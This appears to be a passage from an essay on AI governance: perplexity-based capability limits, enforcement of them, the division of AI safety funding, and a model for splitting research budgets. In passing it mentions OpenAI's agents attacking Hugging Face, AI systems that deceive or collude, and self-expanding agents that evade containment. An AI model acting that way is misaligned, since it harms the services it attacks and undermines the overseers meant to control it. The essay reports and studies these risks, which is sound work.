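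If only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, the essay therefore considers compromise between groups that partly agree the most likely way to reach one. How much a compromise can achieve depends on how the groups' values conflict. If one group wants to preserve the Earth and another wants as many happy minds as possible, the second can settle other planets and both get nearly everything they want. If two groups want to fill the same planets with different kinds of minds, an even split gives each half of what it wants. A kind of mind that scored 80% by both standards would be better for both groups than an even split, but such overlaps may become rarer as each group learns exactly what it wants.

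Bargains are also easier between parties that are easily satisfied. Suppose two sides could fight, and each would have an even chance of ending up with 99% of all resources or with 1%. If every doubling of resources is worth the same to them, as economists often assume for people, each would accept a guaranteed 10% instead of fighting, so they could settle on any division that gives each at least 10%. If each extra unit is worth as much as the last, neither would accept less than half. Assadi warns that the human pattern reflects present-day psychology and could change. Selection among copied minds could easily change it, because a mind that always wants more keeps investing when others stop.

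This is a good reason to make such bargains early, while the parties are still people or have preferences similar to people's. As with votes, a bargain should give shares to the original parties and not to every later copy.

### The capability limits proposed in 2026

In late 2026 the leading AI companies faced both of Fearon's problems. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that the limits should move as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, the safeguards would concern how well people can monitor the models.

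According to the statement, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. It had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Shared standards would let a careful developer slow down without falling behind the others.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it gets any training in reasoning or conversation. Developers usually report its logarithm:

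log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower score is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit and no date.

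Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that every developer already tries to improve, but it misses a lot. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have restrained OpenAI very little until late 2025.

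Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing limits on this one: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and such limits would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that the score ignores.

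The exchange is encouraging because one company revealed something commercially sensitive and its rival responded in kind. But the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, since the companies use different test data. OpenAI tests on its own private code, so outsiders can't check its scores. If it published the code, a rival could train on it and get a high but meaningless score. A country trying to prove the strength of its nuclear forces faces the same difficulty. An independent auditor could reduce the problem for AI companies by testing all their models on text that none of them had seen.

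Adding other tests would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The alternative is to limit what goes into a model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. A company could evade this limit by relabeling that work. Counting all of its work as capabilities work would close the loophole, but would also remove the incentive to shift computing power toward safety. Westover and Sheffield choose a narrower definition that counts only doubtful cases, along with clear ones, as capabilities work.

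### Who would enforce the limits

OpenAI's statement does not name an enforcer. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start giving the public confidence in their safety. They can share safety methods, but a joint promise to hold back models could still violate cartel law, and any company could abandon it.

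Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation. He thinks that one company dropping its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try waiting 14 days. There may be several reasons for the difference, but one would expect it if a company can sustain much less caution alone than under a rule that binds everyone.

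*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a voluntary mechanism that has worked. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Skilled workers in effect refuse to deal with firms that break a norm. That pressure will weaken as AI does more of the work.

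Developers outside an agreement are less of a problem if they depend on its members. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States might be able to act without a treaty. That would change if the Chinese laboratories' own AI became good enough to replace what they now copy.

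In Chassang's terms, OpenAI's proposal is closest to simple altruism, the least durable of the four constitutions. Developers would make a sacrifice, but OpenAI doesn't ask chip makers, cloud providers or large customers to refuse to deal with a developer that passes a limit without safeguards. Amodei comes nearer to enforcement by asking the government to block chip shipments to China and Chinese access to data centres abroad. Researchers could usefully work out which suppliers could refuse service, how they would learn of a violation, and what would stop them from quietly continuing to sell.

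### Agents that only want to expand

Bargains to limit growth fail with an agent that values expansion for its own sake, because it gains nothing by promising to expand less. A deposit that it forfeits if it cheats restrains it only while the deposit is worth more than the growth it could gain by cheating.

Refusing to trade can still work, since it doesn't need the agent's consent. A rare selfish farm dies out among norm enforcers whatever it wants, but only because it can't make beer alone. If it could grow both crops, it would invest all its beer while norm enforcers invested half of theirs, and it could spread from a single farm without first reaching a third of the population. AI systems still depend on people and firms for chips, electricity and repairs. Once systems that want only to expand can supply these for themselves, refusing to trade will no longer contain them, and the others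 would need physical defences or force.

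## How funders and researchers have divided their effort

Research on taxing copies, or on agents that refuse to trade with rule-breakers, gets a small part of AI safety funding. Its share depends on what one counts, because published totals usually combine three kinds of work: technical alignment, general AI governance and selection-focused work. General AI governance covers advice to governments and companies on matters such as safety testing, liability and export controls. Selection-focused work, by far the smallest of the three, studies how competition and coordination among AI agents affect which of them spread. Institutional design includes all selection-focused work and any governance work that changes which behaviour markets reward.

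### The 2016 grant to Hanson

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, agreed to pay for Robin Hanson to spend three years studying futures in which many owners share control of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) gives the total as $277,435. That includes $12,910 added in July 2017 to cover the rising cost of releasing Hanson from teaching, so the original grant was about $264,500.

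Hanson planned to assume that people would reach human-level AI by steadily accumulating software tools, as the software industry always had, with nobody dominating the process. He would then work out the social consequences with the help of a research assistant, and ideally write a book. Open Philanthropy liked that he already had an outline, and was fairly confident that no other funder would pay for the project. It didn't think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and worried mainly that advanced AI might be very different from other software.

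That worry was partly justified. The AI agents of 2026 run on large trained networks, which are quite unlike a collection of separate tools, but several competing companies own them, as Hanson assumed. The book doesn't seem to have appeared. The most likely product of the grant is *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, December 2019), though its date and subject don't prove that the grant paid for it. Scholl and Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how far employers had automated 832 types of US job between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained only about 15% of the variation. This is useful labour economics, but it has very little bearing on which AI systems would multiply.

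The same donors gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, more than 100 times what Hanson received. The money supported a whole laboratory that was building AI as well as studying its safety, so it was only partly an alignment grant. Open Philanthropy's later grant to a Berkeley laboratory that works on AI safety is a fairer comparison. It provided about $2.6 million over three years for computing power, nine times what Open Philanthropy gave Hanson.

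Ratios like these exaggerate the difference in effort. Hanson's grant covered much of one senior economist's research time, while the Berkeley money bought only computing power. Redirecting an economist who already has a university salary costs little, and Open Philanthropy believed Hanson would have done other research without the grant.

### Money in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

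Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, will get more than $70 million over two years. Of the grants Coefficient Giving describes, the closest to economics is $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. Even if only a tenth of that went to economics, it would be more than 20 times the Hanson grant. But Epoch specialises in measuring how fast AI advances, not in studying the values of the systems that outcompete others.

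The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders that together gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the 2025 total. The bulletin puts its 2025 giving at $400 million instead of $351 million, probably because it includes all public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, whatever their purpose.

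Neither source separates governance from technical work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publishes an itemised list, so its grants can at least be sorted by hand. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.33 million in grants. Sorted by the grantees' main activity, roughly $15 million of this is for governance, policy and advocacy, and between $6 million and $9 million is for technical research. The range depends mostly on how one classifies two organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($1.6 million) did technical research for two decades and now does mainly advocacy, while Palisade Research ($1.1 million) runs technical demonstrations intended for policymakers.

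Four groups close to selection-focused work received about $1.1 million, or 3% of the round. The Alignment in Complex Systems group got $706,000, the Center on Long-Term Risk $200,000, Forethought $103,000 and Modeling Cooperation $66,000. So this fund gives more to governance than to technical alignment, and little to selection compared with either.

### Funders that pay for research on many agents

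The specialist funder in this area is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Chief Executive Officer*, 2026). By December 2024 it had listed twelve research grants, worth about $3 million in total at the exchange rates of the time. The two largest, at $500,000 each, went to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the game theory of cooperation between machines, and to a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another.

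Most of these projects study whether a given set of agents will cooperate, which matters for wasteful races but leaves out reproduction. A $293,574 project at the University of Washington comes closer to addressing reproduction, because it studies which cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents that share a common resource. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) records that the foundation awarded £657,000 in new grants in 2024.

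Larger funders have begun to take an interest. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that the company spent the past decade on individual models. The call covers virtual marketplaces, ways to detect dangerous properties of a whole population, and systems for identity and reputation. Researchers who study selection among copies need all of these. Individual grants can reach $300,000 or, in a higher tier, $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Even if the full $10 million went to work on selection, it would be a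 sixteenth of the Resolution grant.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also pays economists. Its Alignment Project has given £27 million to 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what developers could achieve by making systems remember some things and forget others.

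Most of the economics research the UK AI Security Institute wants concerns one person and one AI system with different aims. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invites work on getting honest information from a system that may try to deceive, and on contracts that stay safe when a system has abilities nobody anticipated. It also covers collusion between systems, and whether systems that can read part of each other's code can make credible promises. Work on such promises would help with the agreements between AI systems that Assadi doubts. None of the listed problems is about which systems leave the most copies, so most of this economics belongs with technical alignment.

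The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second funding round in summer 2026, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

AI companies and foundations pay for a different kind of economics. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange matches outside economists with its research team and gives them OpenAI's tools and data. The topics include labour, productivity, inequality, education and public finance, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI funds research into what OpenAI is doing to the economy* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year in areas including jobs and economic impact, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive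 Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives economists up to $200,000 each to study how AI affects workers in workplaces such as banks, factories and laboratories.

These programmes study how AI affects workers and firms, but they could also help in studying selection among agents. A company's usage records might show which agents its customers keep or drop, and whether honesty is related to that choice. This would be direct evidence on the first term of the Price equation from real markets instead of simulated ones.

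### How many people, and what they think

In 2022 the equivalent of about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 100 on governance and other non-technical work. By September 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500, although a more thorough search for organisations may account for some of the rise.

Very few of these people worked on selection. Conitzer's group and Forethought had about eight each, the Alignment in Complex Systems group and the Center on Long-Term Risk about five each, and Softmax, a company that works on aligning groups of agents, about three. Together they had about 29 people, under 3% of the total, and several of them spent much of their time on other questions.

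Such headcounts are rough. They cover people at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so they miss many academics who do similar research under another name, and Chinese institutes in particular. The count lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one member estimated that it had about 18 technical researchers. The count can also be too high. It lists 25 governance staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI.

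Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers on how they would divide effort between technical alignment and the study of selection. The nearest evidence comes from the UK institute, which says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates, including economics and game theory. This is one funder's opinion about economics in general, so it can't show that researchers as a whole want more work on copied minds.

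### Who does the selection-focused work

Much of the work on selection comes from university economists whose salaries don't depend on safety funders, such as Ely and Szentes, who modelled machines that make more machines, and Chassang, who built the simulated beer farms. Their university posts aren't counted in any total for AI safety, so the totals make the field look smaller than it is. Gillian Hadfield, who with Andrew Koh asked whether language models have stable preferences, has support from the Templeton Foundation for field work among the Turkana of Kenya. Her *Current Research* connects the cultural evolution of norms with AI alignment.

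University posts give these economists independence but also let them drop the subject. A professor who writes one paper on self-promoting machines may return to auctions or contracts if no journal or funder wants a second.

A few non-profit groups work on the subject over longer periods. Forethought publishes on lock-in and on bargains between different values. Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, leads the Alignment in Complex Systems group in Prague. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $706,000 for the Prague group, but $306,000 of that was a matching pledge, which the group could collect only by finding other donors. Both groups also work on questions unrelated to copying, and the fund gave them general support, so the grants are an upper limit on how much of this money went to research on selection.

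A third group works on game theory for interacting AI systems. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* includes Conitzer, Kulveit, Caspar Oesterheld and Lewis Hammond in its list of researchers, and evolutionary game theory, which Chassang uses, in its list of methods. Hammond is research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Because so few people work in the area, the same people tend to be researchers, advisers and funders, and a mistaken idea about which problems matter could easily spread among them.

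### How far the totals depend on classification

The table shows the most comparable figures. It uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund because its grants can be sorted one by one, but the fund supports more policy work than most funders and gave only about 6% of the eleven funders' total for 2025.

| Kind of work | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | People, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
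| Technical alignment | $6–9 million | about 600 |
| General AI governance | about $15 million | about 500 |
| Selection-focused work | about $1.1 million | about 30, included in the rows above |

The rest of the fund's money went to areas such as biosecurity, forecasting and journalism.

The share in the last row depends the most on definitions. Three more grantees study how values or intelligent behaviour arise in groups and societies: Principles of Intelligence, the Meaning Alignment Institute and the Plurality Institute. Adding them raises the selection-focused share from 3% to 7%. Counting all governance as institutional design raises it to about half. One could therefore use the same list of grants to argue either that institutional questions are neglected or that they are already well funded.

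Macroscopic's funding raises a similar problem. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026, and its priorities within AI safety are misuse, AI welfare, and cooperation between AI systems. If a third of the 2026 money went to cooperation, that and the $10 million call would make up about 2.4% of the eleven funders' expected giving. The call alone makes up about 0.6%. Research that measures which systems multiply must be a small part of either amount.

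People also disagree about whether some economics research counts as AI safety. defun (2024), in *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, questioned three grants that Open Philanthropy made between 2020 and 2023 for work at MIT under Neil Thompson on the trends and impacts of AI and computing. A commenter replied that these were never AI safety grants, although the work was important for safety. The three grants total $16.7 million, about 60 times the Hanson grant, so any estimate of Open Philanthropy's spending on the economics of AI depends heavily on whether it includes them.

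Grants for using AI well are at the outer edge of this funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $75.8 million in 2025 for AI that serves the public, more than any of the eleven safety funders except Coefficient Giving. Tallies of safety funding exclude this money and what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. Excluding the company spending probably matters more, because it makes total effort look less weighted toward technical work than it is.

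### Why the split looks like this

Part of the reason is that funders can check the results of technical projects. Tice and colleagues, for example, measured how much their training documents reduced misaligned choices. A theory about which values win over centuries produces no comparable results, and the people who work on such theories, including Assadi and Kulveit, are often pessimistic about solutions. This explanation is weaker now than it was in 2016, since work by Chassang and by Pilgrim and colleagues has shown that researchers can run small selection experiments with ordinary language models.

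Funders themselves attribute this to a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers who can find and check projects for them. The eleven funders in the bulletin have about 110 staff for AI safety, each of whom would have to place about $16 million in 2026.

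Funders can double the budget of a laboratory with a track record much more quickly than they can build a field from a few scattered economists. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to spend more, including on higher salaries and on computing power, which technical laboratories can use in much larger amounts than theorists can.

Junior talent seems less scarce. The Cooperative AI Foundation had 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships and chose 16, or about one in nine. The Alignment Project funded about one in 13 of its applicants. Application numbers are a poor measure of quality, but they don't suggest that young researchers avoid questions about many agents. The field more likely lacks senior people who could lead a group, and grant-makers who know enough economics to judge one.

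Funders' priorities also depend on how they expect AI to arrive. A funder who expects "foom" has little reason to study competition among copies. Open Philanthropy didn't go that far, but its doubts about Hanson's scenario show that it had other futures in mind. Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and has set up a team to plan for that case. A funder planning for that case will usually prefer a method that developers can use next year to a theory of markets that don't exist yet.

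The commercial interests of AI companies partly explain this division. Customers want agents that do what they're told, so companies profit from some alignment research and have a reason to help fund it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. No company profits in the same way from research into a tax on copies. Even a company that would welcome the results would get only a fraction of the benefit of a safer population of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to address some of the dangers of interacting agents but not others.

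These interests may also influence philanthropy, but that is harder to establish. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Forbes India reports that they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

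Funders' grants and statements mostly suggest that these ties have not made them reluctant to support research that might reduce AI companies' profits. Tuna argues that managing AI's risks needs coordination across companies and countries. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood more money after Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Commercial interest is therefore a weak explanation of philanthropists' choices, though it is a good explanation of what the companies' own economics programmes study. Lack of staff and short timelines better explain what philanthropists fund.

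The amount of funding may soon change more than the reasons for how it is divided. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the next wave of safety funding depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, up from an estimated $38 billion in March. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

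Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If grant-makers are still scarce by then, the money that does go to AI safety will probably go first to organisations that can already absorb tens of millions of dollars. Nearly all of those organisations do technical or general policy work.

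## Dividing a budget and noticing mistakes

A grant-maker who judges applications one at a time lets the mix of applications determine how the budget is divided, and most applications come from organisations that already exist. Dividing the money deliberately requires a few rough estimates, and writing them down shows which ones the division depends on.

### From a probability to a split

The calculation starts with p, the probability that selection among copied minds keeps changing values in the long run instead of ending when somebody locks in an early set of them. This probability should usually be higher than that of Assadi's evolutionary future, because it also covers cases where selection continues and leads to a world that people like.

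The funder then estimates how much each kind of research would achieve in each case. The figures below are illustrative. Each is the value, in arbitrary units, of doubling all funders' combined spending on that kind of research.

| | Lock-in | Continued selection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | 10 | 2 |
| Institutional design | 2 | 5 |

Technical work is most valuable under lock-in, because early values then last. It is also useful under selection, since cheaper alignment and better inspection affect which systems spread. Institutional work has some value even under lock-in, because someone still has to decide who gets to lock in which values.

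Weighting each payoff by its probability gives:

technical weight = 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

institutional weight = 2(1 − p) + 5p = 2 + 3p

At p = 60% the weights are 5.2 and 3.8. Turning them into a budget split requires an assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less useful. An article in a series on this question, introduced by Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), argues that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds about the same amount of progress. Some problems in a field are far cheaper to solve than others, and people tend to solve the cheap ones first. Cotton-Barratt points out that new drugs have reached the American market at a fairly steady rate even though spending on drug research has grown exponentially.

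With logarithmic returns, the best split is proportional to the weights.

| Assumption | Technical | Institutional |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of continued selection | 58% | 42% |
| 73% chance | 50% | 50% |
| 90% chance | 37% | 63% |
| 60% chance, institutional payoffs halved | 73% | 27% |

Halving the institutional payoffs changes the split as much as lowering p from 60% to 28% would. A funder who has spent months refining p and an afternoon estimating the payoffs should probably have spent more of that time on the payoffs.

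Moderate errors also do little harm. If 58 to 42 is right and the field divides its money 37 to 63, the loss is equivalent to an 8% budget cut. A split of 97 to 3 is equivalent to a 56% cut. These losses depend on the logarithmic rule, which Cotton-Barratt expects to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher. One count of leading researchers fitted a square-root curve in new fields. If both kinds of research followed that curve, the best split at 60% would be 65 to 35.

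### Where the next dollar goes

A split of 58 to 42 describes the whole field's spending, so copying it in one funder's grants makes sense only if everyone else has already reached it. A single funder needs to compare the value of the next dollar in each area. With logarithmic returns, that value is proportional to the area's weight divided by what the field already spends there, so for a given weight, an extra dollar is worth more in a neglected area.

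In September 2025, about 600 people worked on technical alignment and 30 on selection. At those headcounts, one more person on selection is worth about 15 times as much as one more on technical work, or about three times as much with square-root returns. But institutional design also includes some governance work. If that brings the number of people working on institutional design to 250, the advantage falls to less than two to one. If all 500 governance people count, one more person on technical work is worth slightly more.

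The formula also assumes that a dollar buys the same quality of work in both areas. If no suitable economist is looking for a grant, the next dollar for selection has to go toward finding or training one. Cotton-Barratt stresses that a funder should compare what would happen with and without the extra money. A grant to a professor who would have written the same paper anyway achieves very little.

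### If both programmes must succeed

The analysis so far assumes that the benefits of each programme don't depend on the other's success. Lo and Zhao's distinction between installing alignment and sustaining it suggests that this may be wrong. Incentives can't favour helpful systems until someone knows how to build them, and those systems can't last if the incentives favour something else. If the outcome is good only when both programmes succeed, the chance of a good outcome is one programme's chance of success multiplied by the other's.

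Suppose each of the two programmes has a chance of success equal to its share of the budget.

| Technical to institutional | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 25% |
| 58 to 42 | 24% |
| 73 to 27 | 20% |
| 97 to 3 | 3% |

The separate payoffs and p no longer matter, because there is only one payoff and it requires both programmes to succeed. If both are necessary only when selection continues, the best split is between 50 to 50 and the 83 to 17 that the first model gives when lock-in is certain.

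If both programmes need to succeed, the next grant should usually go to the one more likely to fail. Suppose technical work has a 50% chance of success and institutional work 10%, so both succeed 5% of the time. A grant that adds five points to the technical chance raises the joint chance to 5.5%. Adding five points to the institutional chance instead raises the joint chance to 7.5%, a gain five times as large. The exception is when a programme is so unpromising that money barely changes its chances.

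### Whether anyone can prevent selection

Institutional work might be as unpromising as Assadi suspects. If the best effort people could reasonably make would cut the chance of a bad competitive outcome only from 27% to 25%, the most anyone can gain is two percentage points, however much is at stake.

Assadi's reason, that competition may override any decision to restrain it, links p to the institutional payoff under selection, which the model treats as separate. A funder who raises p from 60% to 90% after deciding that competition usually overrides what governments want should also expect less from research that advises governments. If they cut the payoff from 5 to 2, the best split stays at 58 to 42. If they raised p only because many more firms had begun selling agents, they could keep the payoff at 5, and the best split would be 37 to 63.

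The argument works best against rules that oppose competition directly, such as a ban on a profitable practice, and less well against rules that use competition. If large customers pay more for agents that pass honesty tests, developers have a reason to supply honest agents, and strong selection then helps. History is also an imperfect guide. Assadi concedes that for most of it, nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global coordination problems.

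Attempts at control can also do harm. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between states may be better than promoting a world government, which could turn into a lasting tyranny. A funder can include this risk when estimating a project's value. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a bad competitive outcome by two percentage points but raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by one. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project is worth half of what it first seemed, and if the tyranny would be twice as bad, it is worth nothing. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that even without such a project, AI may concentrate global power and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations.

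Some people object to controlling future values at all. Hanson accepts that values will keep drifting. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that if the drift would lead to a world we would find worthless even on reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more control. Almost any beings would be glad of the process that produced them, even beings who wanted to maximise suffering, so we can't defend drift just by saying we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith still takes discomfort with control seriously and wants to leave room for moral progress, which is a reason to prefer rules that later generations can amend.

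### Hanson's case for waiting

Even a tractable problem may not be worth much money yet. Hanson made the general case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019). People who wait will know more, and the money they save can grow. Engineers can work through the ways a nuclear plant might fail once they have a design, but not from a vague description. Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to start a field on nuclear war, and concluded that a field is worth building only shortly before people need it.

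Hanson allowed one exception, which depends on how suddenly AI arrives. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If AI comes in a single unpredictable jump, the chance of it arriving is about 0.5% every year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it comes through thousands of small steps and people are only halfway there, the next few years are almost safe. He expected small steps, partly because the most cited papers in any field account for a fairly small fraction of its citations. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

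Hanson therefore wanted people who think about the future to spread out across scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. This agrees with the budget model. If each scenario needs its own research and returns are logarithmic, the best share for each is proportional to its probability multiplied by its payoff. Hanson told AI Impacts that 100 people were probably enough for abstract thinking about AI risk, and that ten might be.

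The long timeline has fared worst. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson later gave 2150 as his median date and was fairly sure that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, almost double its author's earlier estimate. In January 2026, a forecaster at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, made predictions about software engineering that looked much too conservative a month later, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Hanson also said in 2019 that experienced AI researchers uniformly thought human-level AI was not close. By early 2026, many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *What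 the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

His complaint that people had no concrete systems to study has also expired. Researchers can now watch thousands of agents compete, cooperate and cheat.

The prediction of gradual progress has held up better. 80,000 Hours describes AI as getting a bit more useful every month for years, even as the mood around it swung widely. Nothing so far resembles one project suddenly overtaking the world. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023) quotes Hanson as giving that scenario much less than a 1% chance, because it requires an advance that is unusually large, broad and well hidden from rivals. Fast but gradual progress by several developers is close to the setting in which selection among copied minds matters most.

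Hanson's rule about when to build a field also still holds, but it now supports building this one. Cole reports that Anton Korinek moved from studying financial crises to AI in 2015, and the economics volume he co-edited for the National Bureau of Economic Research appeared eleven years later. If institutional research on copied minds takes half as long, a field that starts in 2027 will have results in about 2032, which could easily be too late.

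### Acting while people control deployment

Early money loses much of its effect if others will do the same work later. Suppose cumulative spending on a subject grows by 25% a year. With logarithmic returns, a grant equal to a year's growth puts the subject a year ahead at first, but only about six weeks ahead ten years later. Early work is therefore most valuable when somebody has to make a decision soon, or when it brings in people who would otherwise never join.

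Both seem to apply here. People still decide which systems run, and Lo and Zhao argue for setting up incentives before that ends. Funders can save unspent money for later, but they can't recover the next five years of an economist who spends them on something else.

Being late would also be costly because rare types take a long time to recover. In Lo and Zhao's model, the expected number of cycles before a rarer type catches up is at least:

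ln(1 / z) / d

Here z is the ratio of the rarer type's numbers to the other's, and d is how much faster the rarer type grows per cycle. If helpful systems have fallen to 1% of the selfish systems' numbers and new rules then give them a 1% growth advantage per cycle, they need at least 460 cycles on average to catch up. At three months a cycle, that is about 115 years.

Policy ideas need time to mature too. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints an argument by Andy Hall of Stanford about the political reaction to job losses from AI. Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, and he argues that bad ideas will overwhelm governments that have no good ones ready by then. A sudden scandal about self-copying agents could likewise lead to bad rules on copying if no good proposals are ready.

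These arguments justify paying now for pilots, measurement and training, which cost little compared with a large technical laboratory. They don't justify moving most of the money at once, because early work is easy to get wrong and a rule adopted too soon may be hard to remove.

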